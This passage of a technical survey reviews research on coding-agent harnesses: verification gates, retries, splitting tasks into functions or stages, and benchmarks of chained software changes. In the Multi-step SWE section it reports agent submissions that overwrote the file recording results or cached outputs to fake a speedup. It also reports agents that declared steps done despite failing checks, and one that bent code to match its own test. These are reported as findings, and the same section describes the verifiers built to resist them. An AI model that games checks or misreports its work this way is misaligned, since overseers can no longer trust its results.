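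Stronger models can also gain from checks that don't block progress. In *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 made ten attempts at each of a large set of office and coding tasks, then checked the results against the source files. Choosing the best attempt raised the average score by 4.4 and 4.1 points, respectively, over a single attempt. Revising the chosen attempt based on the checks increased the gains to 6.2 and 6.4 points. About two thirds of the improvement came from making several attempts and choosing among them, and the rest came from correction. The whole process costs far more than a single attempt.

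### When to stop the run

Across the coding experiments, the evidence is strongest that an extra attempt helps, provided that a check can recognize a good one. Feedback adds to this effect when it gives a capable agent new information about the program. The evidence that blocking has a separate effect is weaker. A gate makes the agent try again by keeping it from the next stage, but ending the run when the attempts are used up doesn't raise the success rate, because a stopped run also counts as a failure.

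A check that stops the agent will block even correct work if it can never pass. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested checks that models had written for agents' work. Between 88% and 96% of the false rejections came from checks that rejected everything on their task, right or wrong, so retries could not get past them. In one batch, about 70 of 222 checks rejected everything. Model judges can also be far too strict. When Im gave GPT-5.6 Sol the policy document, the model caught all 11 forbidden changes in a sample but also failed 40 of the 55 runs that people had judged fully correct. Systems that use a separate evaluator agent as the gate could have the same problem.

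In the six-stage example, the task succeeded 95% of the time with perfect gates and three tries per stage. If one gate in twenty rejects everything, a harness that stops after three tries succeeds about 70% of the time, while one that keeps the last attempt and moves on succeeds about 90% of the time. If 70 gates in 222 reject everything, those success rates fall to about 10% and 65%.

Stopping the agent has benefits that the success rate doesn't measure. It saves the compute that later stages would waste and warns the owner that something is wrong. It also prevents irreversible damage, as the airline's cancellation gate did. For an ordinary coding stage, a harness can get most of the benefit by holding the agent back for a few tries, then letting it continue with the failure clearly marked in the final report. A hard stop is better kept for actions that can't be reversed, and for checks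 that someone has tested on correct work.

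## Splitting a problem by hand, by prompt or by training

The experiments in the last section varied what happened after a failed check. The effect of splitting a problem is harder to isolate because splits usually come with checks and retries. The effect also depends on whether a person writes the split in advance, a model produces it when prompted, or developers train a model to produce splits that work.

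### Task networks written by people

Agent K's stages were designed by hand for one kind of job. Planning researchers use a more general form, the hierarchical task network, which lists ways to break a task into smaller ones until each is simple enough to carry out. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026) gave such networks to an agent called ProcLLM in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*. Their travel network splits a request into four tasks: understanding the request, choosing a departing flight, choosing a return flight and choosing a hotel. It then splits choosing the departing flight into learning how the flight-search tool works and writing the chosen flight in a notes file.

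The agent worked on four kinds of non-software task: booking trips, finding a dish for a list of ingredients, stacking blocks and moving units around a map. It had at most 100 turns per task. With a hand-written network, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b got the first flight right on 35 of 43 travel requests, both flights on 26, and both flights and the hotel on 17. Without a network, it never got the first flight right.

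A score of zero suggests that the agent without a network had a more basic problem than planning. Hsiao and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b often read the request, read the rules, and then reread both until it ran out of turns. In the block-stacking task, adding a requirement to the goal that the agent have notes on both files reduced the problem. So part of the network's benefit was a reminder to take notes, which one more sentence in the prompt could provide. The network also added gates. A second model call checked each subtask before the agent could move on, while the agent without a network had only a check on the finished task.

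For the block and map tasks, Hsiao and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a network from the problem description and two example entries. Agents with these networks did better than agents with none, but had mixed results compared with agents using the hand-written networks. Hsiao and colleagues say the model's networks were generally less specific than their own.

### A million moves with a vote on each

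*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took hand-made splitting much further. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER uses a fresh model call for each move, and each call receives the rules, a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The call returns the next move and the new position, which the harness passes to the next call.

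No test checks the moves. The harness asks for the same move several times and accepts an answer once it has k more votes than any other answer. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls agree on the same wrong move (the worst case), the right move wins the vote with probability

1/[1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

Without voting, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves would make about a thousand mistakes in the whole puzzle. Requiring the winning move to lead by three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any mistake in the puzzle to about 0.1%. MAKER used a lead of three with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, and made no mistakes.

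Splitting the task was not enough by itself, since a million separate calls without voting would almost certainly have failed. Small steps made the voting affordable, because votes only add up when answers match exactly, and two long sequences of moves rarely match if each contains a few errors. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with a 1% error rate per move and a 95% target chance of solving the whole puzzle, giving each call 100 moves costs about twice as much as giving it one, and giving it 1,000 moves costs more than 10,000 times as much.

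This reverses the earlier advice on spacing checks, which was based on a check taking the same amount of work at any stage length. A vote repeats the work it checks, so voting on a longer stage takes more work.

Voting also adds no information from outside the model, so it can't catch a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. In the MAKER run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced such cases by discarding very long or badly formatted answers, on the theory that both are signs of faulty reasoning. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, against roughly 0.1% for short ones.

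Two obstacles make it hard to apply this result to ordinary programming. First, two correct functions seldom have the same text, so votes on code would have to compare what the functions do. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could judge whether two answers are equivalent, but this would reintroduce a check that can be wrong. The second and larger obstacle is that people chose the size of the steps and put a complete strategy in the prompt, so each call only had to apply it. Meyerson and colleagues say that they were testing execution and that finding good splits automatically remains an open problem. In early experiments on multiplying long numbers, they had models divide the problem and vote on the divisions, and they call the results promising.

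### Functions written separately

For programs, the natural place to cut is between functions. Zelikman, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Parsel*, had a language model choose the cuts, write each function separately and then try the functions in different combinations. It works like this:

1. A model writes a plan in words and turns it into an outline. Each entry describes one function, and indentation shows which functions use which. The outline may include tests for some of them.
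2. A code model writes several versions of each function. It sees descriptions of the functions that this one calls, but not their code.
3. An ordinary program assembles the versions into complete programs and runs the tests until a combination passes.

If every function has its own tests, Parsel chooses implementations for the innermost functions first and works upward, so the tests in effect gate each function. In the main experiment few functions had tests, so Parsel mostly had to test whole combinations of implementations.

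On the competition-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, Parsel solved 25.5%, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier system. To test whether the plan was responsible, Zelikman and colleagues gave the same plans to the same code model and asked for complete Python programs. With the same amount of generated code, this solved 6% of a sample of 100 problems. So most of the gain came from writing the functions separately and recombining them, rather than from the plan itself. Recombining also let Parsel test many more programs without generating more code, and its success rate kept rising with the number it tested.

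Splitting helps less on easier problems when the comparison is fair. Parsel raised GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval from 67% to 85%, but the 67% is for a single program with no tests. GPT-4 reached 81.1% when it wrote 32 complete programs for each exercise and used the same model-written tests to choose one. Splitting therefore added four percentage points, or about seven exercises. The exercises that only Parsel solved needed 4.2 functions on average, compared with 2.8 for those GPT-4 could also solve alone, so splitting seems to matter more as programs grow.

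### When a prompted split helps

Parsel sets out all its functions in advance, but an agent can also choose one step, carry it out, and use the result to choose the next. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches and simpler prompts on GPT-4o mini. The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Method | Code (HumanEval) | Mathematics (MATH) | Story with five trivia answers | Questions across documents (HotpotQA) |
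|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 83.6 | 17.1 | 46.5 | 60.3 |
| Reason step by step, one call | 86.2 | 50.1 | 49.6 | 63.2 |
| Plan and solve, one call | 84.5 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 62.1 |
| Choose each step after seeing the last | 89.9 | 44.7 | 61.5 | 53.3 |
| Full plan first, then separate calls | 82.5 | 52.1 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| Full plan with parallel branches | 84.3 | 48.0 | 64.3 | 65.2 |

The best method depended on the task. Planning everything first worked best on the mathematics problems and worst on the code, where it did slightly worse than no plan. Choosing one step at a time worked best on the code. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the nature of the work, since programming proceeds by repeated refinement, while a story can be written in parallel pieces.

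The explanation is plausible, but the code result is weaker than it looks. HumanEval has 164 exercises, so step-by-step action beat one-call reasoning by about six exercises. On a second set of coding questions, which another model graded, one-call reasoning scored higher (6.76 against 6.35 out of 10). Liu and colleagues suspect that the step-by-step agent did worse there because it could not run code. If so, much of its advantage in programming comes from feedback, and choosing steps late helps mainly because the agent can use that feedback.

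Splitting also used much more compute. In the story task, a full plan with separate calls used ten times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the one-call prompt that used the most. Liu and colleagues therefore built a selector in which a model chooses a method for each question and switches to another if a second call rates confidence in the answer as low. It scored 88.6 on HumanEval, slightly below always acting step by step, and used about a quarter as many tokens as the fixed methods did on average. Across all the benchmarks, about 85% of its final answers came from direct or one-call methods, so most of these questions did not need an explicit split.

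They also varied the sizes of the planning model and the model that carried out the plan, using MATH problems and three sizes of Qwen2.5. A larger model helped in both roles, but far more in carrying out the plan. One possible explanation is that a mediocre plan is still usable if each part is easy for the model that has to do it.

### Parts that the solver cannot do

A split that looks right to a person can be useless to a particular model, because how easy a part is depends on the solver. Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, using tasks where the model sees only example inputs and outputs and has to find a short program that turns one into the other. One model proposes the next intermediate result, and a second model, the solver, writes an operation to produce it.

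In one of their examples, the program must turn the list [9, 1, 4, 0, 1] into [14, 4], which it can do by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. The right first sub-goal is therefore [7, −1, 2, −2, −1]. A proposed sub-goal of [7, 0, 2, 3, −1] matches it in three of five places, but the solver cannot reach it because no operation in the language can turn the two 1s in the input into different numbers.

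Without special training, three models solved few of 200 such tasks, and two of them solved more when they proposed intermediate results. Llama-3.1-8B went from 5 tasks to 15 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B from 15 to 20, while Qwen2.5-14B fell from 14 to 12. Each count comes from a single run, so only Llama's gain is clearly more than noise. Llama still failed 185 tasks, because splitting a problem did not teach it how to solve the parts.

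Fine-tuning both roles on the task raised Llama to 56. Zenkner and colleagues then trained two versions of the splitting model a little further. One kept learning to copy the reference splits, which came from the programs that generated the tasks, and reached 61. The other was also rewarded when its sub-goal made it easier for the solver to find the right operation, and reached 69. This result also comes from one run, but experiments with small models trained from scratch, repeated five times, agree with it. On the list-processing benchmark DeepCoder, the copying model matched the reference sub-goal in 79% of steps and the rewarded model in only 32%. But the solver wrote the right operation more often when it worked from the rewarded model's sub-goals (87% against 73%), and the whole system solved more tasks (73.6% against 66.5%).

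The solver still did far better with the reference splits than with any learned split, solving 94.7% of the DeepCoder tasks when it received them directly. No one can reach that figure on a new problem, because each reference sub-goal comes from a finished solution. However, across 2,000 test tasks, the rewarded system solved about 63 that the solver could not solve with the reference splits, nearly always with a different program. In a third set of tasks, where the order of the parts was fixed, the reward made no difference, as Zenkner and colleagues had predicted.

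A splitter tuned to one solver has to be trained again when the solver changes. People who write stages by hand face a milder version of this problem whenever they upgrade the model.

### Training a model to write programs in parts

*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trains models to split programs the way Parsel does. One model call splits a program into n functions, and k calls then write versions of each function, for nk + 1 calls in all. Combining one version of each function gives up to kⁿ different programs. With eight versions of each function, 33 calls yield up to 4,096 programs when there are four functions, and 49 calls yield up to 262,144 when there are six.

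Decugis and colleagues don't expect splitting a program into functions to help with a single attempt. A model that writes a whole program can see the functions it has already written and adapt the next one to them. In a split program, the model writes each function from the plan alone, so it loses whatever the plan leaves out. This lowers accuracy somewhat, and with only one version of each function, there is nothing to recombine that could make up for the loss.

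The benefit appears with more versions. Suppose that the plan is sound, and that each version of a function is right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that at least one combination is entirely right is

[1 − (1 − q)ᵏ]ⁿ

This is the formula for perfect gates, with the number of versions in place of the retry budget. If q is 0.3 and there are four functions, a single program is correct 0.8% of the time. Eight versions of each function can be combined into a correct program 79% of the time, while eight whole programs, about the same amount of writing, include a correct one only 6% of the time. So a single test of the finished program can replace the gates after each function, if running it thousands of times takes little compute.

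The formula assumes that each function is either right or wrong, regardless of how the others are written. Decugis and colleagues checked this on 20 splits that had each produced at least one working program. In 17 of them, the passes and failures matched the assumption exactly. Across all 20, 859 of the 893 combinations made only of functions that had worked in at least one combination also worked together. Because every split had at least one success, the results are weak evidence about plans whose parts could never fit together.

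### What the training changed

Without training, splitting problems made the models worse. Qwen 2.5 7B solved 14% of the contest problems in LiveCodeBench when it wrote whole programs and 11% when it split the problems itself and wrote functions for the parts. Decugis and colleagues call this drop the format tax and suggest that it comes from training on complete answers. Only 65% of the solutions in one standard collection of contest problems contain any functions.

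The training uses two copies of the model. One copy learns to write splits while the other, held fixed, writes the functions, and then they swap roles. For each problem, the first copy writes eight splits, the second writes eight versions of every function, and the harness tests up to 512 combinations per split. The reward favours splits that lead to at least some correct programs over splits that do well on average. This works against the usual effect of reinforcement learning, which improves a model's first answer but makes its answers more alike, so extra attempts add less.

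The table shows the share of 279 LiveCodeBench problems that Qwen 2.5 7B solved after each kind of training, for a given number of generated tokens per problem.

| Tokens per problem | Ordinary training | Training for success within eight tries | DecompRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
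| 500,000 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

One DecompRL attempt averages about 4,000 tokens, so the 0.18 at the top is close to the result of a single attempt. Ordinary training is well ahead there because it can write nine or ten whole programs with the same number of tokens. DecompRL overtakes it somewhere below 50,000 tokens. At 500,000 tokens, DecompRL leads ordinary training by four points, about 11 problems, and the stronger comparison in the middle column by two points, about 6 problems. Decugis and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to find solutions to hard problems, which could then serve as training data, rather than as a replacement for ordinary training.

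Splitting the problem makes programs faster to generate but not to test. To produce 512 candidate programs, the split model generated about 4,000 tokens, while writing whole programs took 198,000. But in Decugis and colleagues' breakdown of one training step, running the tests took 11,878 seconds either way, so total time fell only from 14,000 seconds to 11,900. The saving was larger on systems with few GPUs and many CPUs.

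These success rates also count a problem as solved if any candidate passes the hidden tests, which someone else wrote. In practice, an agent has to pick one program, and with thousands of candidates even a good check lets many wrong ones through. If one of 4,096 programs is right and the check passes 1% of the wrong ones, about 41 wrong programs pass along with the right one. Recombination therefore needs a stricter final test than a few retries do.

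### How model-made splits go wrong

*Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods that use extra compute when a model answers, and sorts them by whether people, models or both divide the work. When people write the split in advance, the model doesn't have to plan it, and the split can include checks for known weaknesses, but it can't adapt to an unusual input. A model that divides the problem itself can adapt, but it sometimes skips a necessary step or adds an irrelevant one.

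Decugis and colleagues give an example of a split that shows both kinds of trouble. The program must find the smallest number that is at least n and has only 1s in binary, so 5 gives 7 and 10 gives 15. This takes a few lines of code, but the trained model planned six functions. One was described as a placeholder for any additional logic, and another counted the 1s in a number, though the model's draft of the main function never used it.

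The needless functions do little harm beyond the tokens they use. The plan's description of a useful one is a more serious problem, because it asks for the smallest power of two greater than or equal to n, and the draft of the main function subtracts one from it. For n = 4 this gives 3, when the answer is 7. The paper reports that the split still led to correct programs, so at least one version of some function must have departed from the plan, which let the program pass the final test. An agent that followed the plan and checked each function only against its description would have passed every gate and failed the task.

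This happens when a plan fixes an interface (what each part receives and returns) before anyone has written the code behind it. Similarly, GPT-4 could write a program to convert a decimal number to binary on its own, but not with Parsel. The plans often asked one function to update a number held by another, which doesn't work in Python because a function can't change its caller's integer. Every version of that function was likely to fail for the same reason, so generating more versions would not have helped. In the arithmetic above, a bad plan limits the success rate however large k is.

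Most of the remedies avoid committing to a single plan. Parsel used up to 16 different outlines for each HumanEval exercise, and DecompRL got its best results by trying many splits per problem. Parsel also reports that when a function was hard to fix, its human user often had more success adding tests than rewriting the description. An agent that chooses one step at a time avoids some early commitments, but it works with less of the whole problem in view. The planner agent in Anthropic's harness for long coding runs also has to decide how much to settle in advance.

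Parts that work separately can also conflict because no one planned how they would fit together. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes such conflicts as the main difficulty of solving parts in parallel, and early mistakes reaching later parts as the main difficulty of solving them in sequence. Voting, or having another model merge the answers, can settle a disagreement between two answers to the same question, but it does little for a mismatch between parts, like the one over dollars in the housing job.

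One problem with training is that the model may learn to split less. As DecompRL's training went on, its splits contained fewer and fewer functions. If this continued, the model would put everything in one function, which is ordinary whole-program writing. The reward encourages this because fewer functions mean fewer interfaces to get wrong. But models that made larger splits gained more from trying 100 splits instead of 10. When Decugis and colleagues added a bonus for larger splits, the model learned to exploit it, so they settled for adjustments that only delay the decline in split size.

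### Whether a person has to make the split

In experiments that compare the two, problem splits written by people usually work better than those written by models. One of Parsel's developers, an experienced competitive programmer, wrote outlines by hand for ten contest problems and solved five in six hours. GPT-3's outlines solved two, with eight attempts at each problem. Ten problems are too few to rule out chance, and GPT-3 is far behind current models, but the result agrees with those for the ProcLLM networks and the reference splits for DeepCoder.

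In each case, though, the person who split the problem also supplied part of the solution. The programmer had to work out an algorithm before writing the outline. The reference sub-goals came from finished programs, and the prompt in MAKER contained a complete strategy for the puzzle. ProcLLM's networks specified which file the agent should write in and what the file should contain. This is partly why the splits helped, and it means they take a lot of work to write for a problem that no one has solved.

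That effort is easiest to justify for jobs that recur, such as Kaggle competitions or travel bookings. For a one-off program, Parsel and DecompRL show that a model can make usable splits if it can try several and has a good test to choose between them. In both, the model chose the functions, but people still supplied the tests used to judge whether programs for the contest problems were correct. These results suggest that someone with a few hours for such a job should work on an end-to-end test before a list of stages.

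These experiments don't test large software projects. They use short puzzles, exercises and simulated errands, and the models are mostly small or several generations old. A current model can write most of these programs whole, so splitting them may add only the burden of following a format. Splitting should matter most in projects with many files, but none of the experiments compares a person's split of such a project with a model's, using the same agent and identical checks.

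## Chains of dependent steps built on correct code or on the agent's own

Several benchmarks from 2026 test agents on chains of changes to real software projects. They all fix the stages in advance, so they can't show whether a better split would help, but some vary the code a step starts from. If an agent does much better starting from correct code than from its own, its earlier errors are hurting its later work, and a gate that caught them could prevent some of that harm. None of these benchmarks stops an agent from continuing after a failed step.

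### Three bugs in a row

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, collected 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects and arranged them in 100 chains. A chain is a series of bugs from one project, nearly always three, in the order in which the developers fixed them. The fixes in a chain change some of the same files, functions or classes. Seven models worked on the chains, each with three ways of managing its context, under three conditions:

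- **Correct code.** Before each bug, the experimenters apply the developers' own fixes and tests for all the earlier bugs in the chain.
- **Own code, new conversation.** The agent's earlier changes stay in place, right or wrong, but it starts each bug with an empty context.
- **Own code, same conversation.** The agent also keeps the transcript of its earlier work.

The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. Every combination of model and context setting did worse on its own code. Keeping the conversation history made almost no difference (36.9%), so most of the loss probably came from the code rather than from lost context. This supports using gates, which can keep wrong code out of later stages.

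The results for GPT-5.5, averaged over the three context settings, show how the gap grows along the chain.

| Starting point | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Own code, new conversation | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Own code, same conversation | 61.9% | 44.7% | 37.8% |

Jin and colleagues then looked at 663 failures on the second and third bugs. In 318 of them (48%), the same model had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Some of these failures would have occurred anyway, because two runs on the same bug often end differently.

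When such a failure could be traced to one shared file, the cause was usually something the agent had left out earlier. Omissions outnumbered unwanted changes by about nine to one. In one chain, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a bug in a JSON schema library by adding a script that reproduced it, but left the library unchanged. The next bug depended on the missing fix, and several tests that used to pass then failed.

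### Why whole chains barely improved

Supplying correct code made much less difference to the share of chains in which the agent fixed every bug, which was 20.0% from correct code and 17.0% from the agent's own (a horizon residual of about 0.16). In those chains, the agent's code has passed the tests for all the earlier bugs at each step, so it is nearly as good a starting point as the developers' code. Most of the gap in single bugs therefore comes from chains that had already failed. Tests for the earlier bugs would have caught most of the damage, since the agents did almost as well on their own code when it had passed those tests.

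These figures give a rough estimate of what a perfect gate could achieve. An agent that fixes 58.9% of bugs from correct code, with one try at each, completes a chain of three about 20% of the time (0.589³ ≈ 0.20). A gate that only keeps errors out of later stages can't improve on that, so any further gain has to come from retries. If a second try succeeded as often as the first, the agent would complete about 57% of chains. If it succeeded only 30% of the time, the agent would complete about 36%. Both estimates assume that the gate has the developers' tests.

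A harness could instead discard a failed fix and let the agent continue. That would remove stray edits, but missing work was the more common problem, and discarding a patch leaves that work undone. To fix as many bugs as possible, it may be worth having a person repair the first failure before the agent continues, which is close to what the correct-code condition measures.

The size of the gap is uncertain, however. In an appendix that groups the chains by source dataset, again averaging over all models and settings, the gap is at most about 11 percentage points. Weighting those groups by their number of chains gives roughly 57% from correct code and 49% from the agent's own, which is hard to reconcile with the overall averages of 58.9% and 36.5%. The selection of chains also favours correct code, because Jin and colleagues kept a chain only if another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more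 than half of its bugs from correct code.

### Milestones in seven projects

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the same comparison with much larger steps in *SWE-Milestone*. A milestone is a group of recorded code changes that together deliver one piece of functionality. They reconstructed 98 milestones from the release histories of seven open-source projects in five languages, and the average milestone changes 27 files. In a continuous run, the agent works through a project's milestones in one codebase. Completing a milestone unlocks the ones that depend on it, even if the agent's work is wrong.

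The strong models scored above 80% on separate milestones that started from correct code. The best score in a continuous run was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

These scores are not shares of milestones solved. Each combines recall, the share of the new tests that the agent's code passes, with precision, which falls when old tests break:

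precision = (new tests fixed + 1)/(new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it stays low if either is low. A typical milestone has about 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that passes all 17 but breaks 100 of the old ones, or 1.6% of them, has a precision of about 15% and a score of about 26%. One early mistake can keep tests failing across many later milestones, lowering the score repeatedly. On a stricter measure, the share of milestones where every test passes, the best agent in the continuous runs reached 13.37%, and most of those milestones came early in the sequence.

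The high scores on separate milestones also come partly from how the benchmark was made. Human annotators ran a strong agent on each milestone separately, looked at the tests it failed, and added to the written requirements details that the agent could not have worked out. After several rounds, the best models typically scored between 80% and 90%.

As the runs went on and scores fell, the agents kept delivering new functionality at a nearly steady rate, but damage to existing behaviour accumulated. A gate that tested only the new work at each milestone would have missed that damage. Deng and colleagues also found that the lowest scores came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly and rarely ran tests. This is a correlation, and agents may rewrite more because they are already struggling.

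### A feature that grows in stages

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows single features through the stages in which developers extended them. In one example, the first stage adds a command that starts a job, the second adds a command that starts a job and waits for the result, and the third lets both commands work with files. The dataset has 73 features and 263 stages. Ten agents attempted every feature, each working on its own code in one continuous session.

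Hidden tests check each stage, and a separate set checks the whole feature on the final code. Wang and colleagues call these checks gates, but they don't block anything, and the agent never learns the results. This is the fourth and hardest level of delegation in the paper, where the user says nothing about earlier work. At the first level the user tells the agent how to fix a failed stage, at the second the user describes the faulty behaviour, and at the third the user says only whether the stage passed.

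The agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and completed the whole feature in 28.5%. Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%. Much of the drop comes from having to pass several stages in a row. Agents that had passed every earlier stage passed the next one 70.1% of the time, so they should complete about 44% of two-stage features (0.627 × 0.701), and they completed 44.4%. For features with five or more stages, the same calculation gives at most 15%, but the agents completed only 1.5%. Those features may have been harder from the start, since the pass rate of agents that had passed every earlier stage did not decline at later stages.

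Agents passed the tests for new behaviour 70.2% of the time after passing a stage and 22.6% of the time after failing one. Some stages are harder than others, so Wang and colleagues also compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, and the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. Weaker agents are more likely to have failed before, which could explain part of this gap, but it also appeared within every agent's results. Earlier defects fully caused 47.1% of the failed later stages and partly caused another 25.9%.

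Of the 273 runs that passed the last stage's check, 69 (25.3%) failed the check on the whole feature. Most of these failures were not cases of correct parts that don't fit together. The published totals imply the following split of the 730 runs.

| | Whole feature passed | Whole feature failed |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage passed | 194 | 11 |
| At least one stage failed | 14 | 511 |

Of the 69 runs that failed the final check, 58 had failed at least one stage and 11 had passed every stage. A gate after each stage, with tests as good as these, would therefore have caught 58 of them, and only an end-to-end check could have caught the other 11. Of the 205 runs that passed every stage, 194 also passed the final check. The bottom row shows that an agent that has failed a stage almost never repairs the feature later without being told, so a harness that lets it continue is mostly wasting compute.

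### Steps that take hours

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses far larger stages. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase, with a time budget of two to four hours per step. In one task, the agent must write an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then update it from version 5.1 to 5.5. In others, it must move an old web application through successive releases of its framework, or speed up one part of a cryptography library after another without changing the library's output.

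Nine models attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of individual steps but solved whole tasks in 18.5% of runs. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks went unsolved by every model in every run. If each step had an independent 56.8% chance of passing, a chain of eight steps would succeed about 1% of the time, so the passes must cluster in certain runs and tasks. Across all models, steps passed 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% of the time after a failed one.

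Zeng and colleagues leave running the steps from correct code to future work. Without that comparison, the effect of inherited errors can't be separated from the effect of task difficulty, since an agent that fails one step of a difficult task would probably fail the next even if it started from correct code.

The checks, called verifiers, are a good model for anyone writing gates. A verifier runs after each step, in a separate container and on a copy of the agent's code, and the run continues whatever the result. Wherever possible, Zeng and colleagues based both the instructions and the checks on something that already defined the right behaviour. For Lua, the agent gets the language's specification and the verifier runs the official test suite. For an old web application, the agent gets the original code and the verifier replays hidden recordings of how that code behaved. The checks test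 almost entirely external behaviour, so a correct solution can be structured differently from the reference solution. Most also retest what earlier steps established.

Zeng and colleagues then attacked their own verifiers. One submission to an early version started a background process that overwrote the file recording the result. Another, on a speed task, cached its outputs and reused them when an input repeated, which made a function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The final verifiers pass the score through a channel that the agent's code can't write to, and change the input on every timed call.

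### How the failing agents checked their work

Few agents failed in these long tasks because they ran out of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time budget. Zeng and colleagues classified a sample of 2,157 final reports from failed and passed steps. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that it was done and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it named failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning a shortcoming still failed verification 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps.

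The failing agents typically stopped when the public sample tests or their own tests passed. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a page-layout engine that passed every public test but miscalculated the size of one kind of element. The public tests had two cases with that kind of element, and the hidden tests had 22. In a mail-server task, Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its workspace gave the opposite order.

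Successful runs of the same steps differed mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In a task on encrypted connections, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent conformance suite from available packages and fixed the bugs it exposed. In a migration task, two agents made the same unrequested upgrade, which changed how the application answered two web requests. Only one compared the new version with the original, noticed the difference and undid the upgrade.

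In the FeatureArc runs, the agent's own tests would have made a poor gate. Agents finished 73.8% of stages with their last test passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests for new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. By the false-pass formula, requiring a passing self-test would have let through about 77% of the correct stages and about 70% of the incorrect ones. Among stages that followed a failed stage and ended with a passing self-test, only 24.5% were correct.

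Failing self-tests didn't help much either. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing self-test, the agent blamed an unrelated or existing problem, but it had checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases. A harness could easily run that check.

The agents also overlooked their earlier mistakes, never noticing the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. These judgements come from a majority vote of three models that read the transcripts. One of the paper's authors, who did not see the votes, agreed with 56 of a sample of 60. In the 50 stages where the agent did notice the error, it repaired it in 34. Those errors were probably easier to spot and fix, but the figures suggest that an agent can often repair its work once it knows about the fault. If so, gates in a long chain may be most valuable for alerting the agent to errors.

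### Finding the step where a model fails

A harness designer with a limited number of gates has to choose which steps get them. *STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to identify the steps that need one, though on arithmetic and time-reasoning questions and with small models of two to eight billion parameters. A larger model splits each question into steps and answers each one. If the small model gets the original question wrong, it tries again with the first step's answer filled in, then the first two, and so on, but it always has to do the last step itself.

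In one example, the model has to work out how much a woman earns each day from selling eggs by adding up the eggs she uses, subtracting them from the total and multiplying by the price. It fails on the original question and when given the sum, but succeeds when also given the result of the subtraction. The smallest number of filled-in steps that lets the model succeed is its minimum scaffolding level, which is two in this case. The procedure resembles the graded hints of dynamic assessment, and it separates questions that a model can answer alone, those it can answer with help and those it can't answer even with all the help available.

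Models with the same overall score needed help in different places. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B both got about 32% of one set of time questions right. But of 65 questions that combined overlapping time periods with counting meeting slots, Qwen2.5-3B failed 15 even with full help, while Granite-3.3-8B failed 5. Help with a single step was often not enough. Qwen2.5-7B answered 22% of such questions correctly with the overlap step filled in, and 44% with the slot-counting step filled in as well.

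These rates slightly overstate the benefit of the help, because a question counts as solved if any of the filled-in versions works, which gives the model several chances. Another model also split the questions into steps, and a different split could put the weak point elsewhere. When An and colleagues had a second model divide the questions, an average of 3.7 of the five most common weak points matched.

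The same probe would work on code. An experimenter could start an agent at each stage of a job in turn, with all the earlier stages correct, and put the strictest gate before the stage where the agent's success rate drops. SciCode, whose scientific programming problems are already split into smaller ones, is well suited to this.

### What correct code gives away

An and colleagues also replaced the filled-in answers with uninformative text, and accuracy on questions that the models had solved with help fell from 100% to about 12%. So the benefit came from the answers themselves, which gave the models part of the solution.

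Correct code also gives the agent information. In the housing job, an agent that starts stage 3 from a correct file learns the price column's name, that it holds dollars, and that somebody chose to drop the 800 sales without a price. A gate that reports only "failed" conveys none of that. In ChainSWE, the correct code contains the developers' fixes and tests for the earlier bugs, including the names and structures they chose. Developers working on that same code wrote the tests for the next bug, so an agent that fixed the earlier bug in a different but valid way could fail those tests without having made an error.

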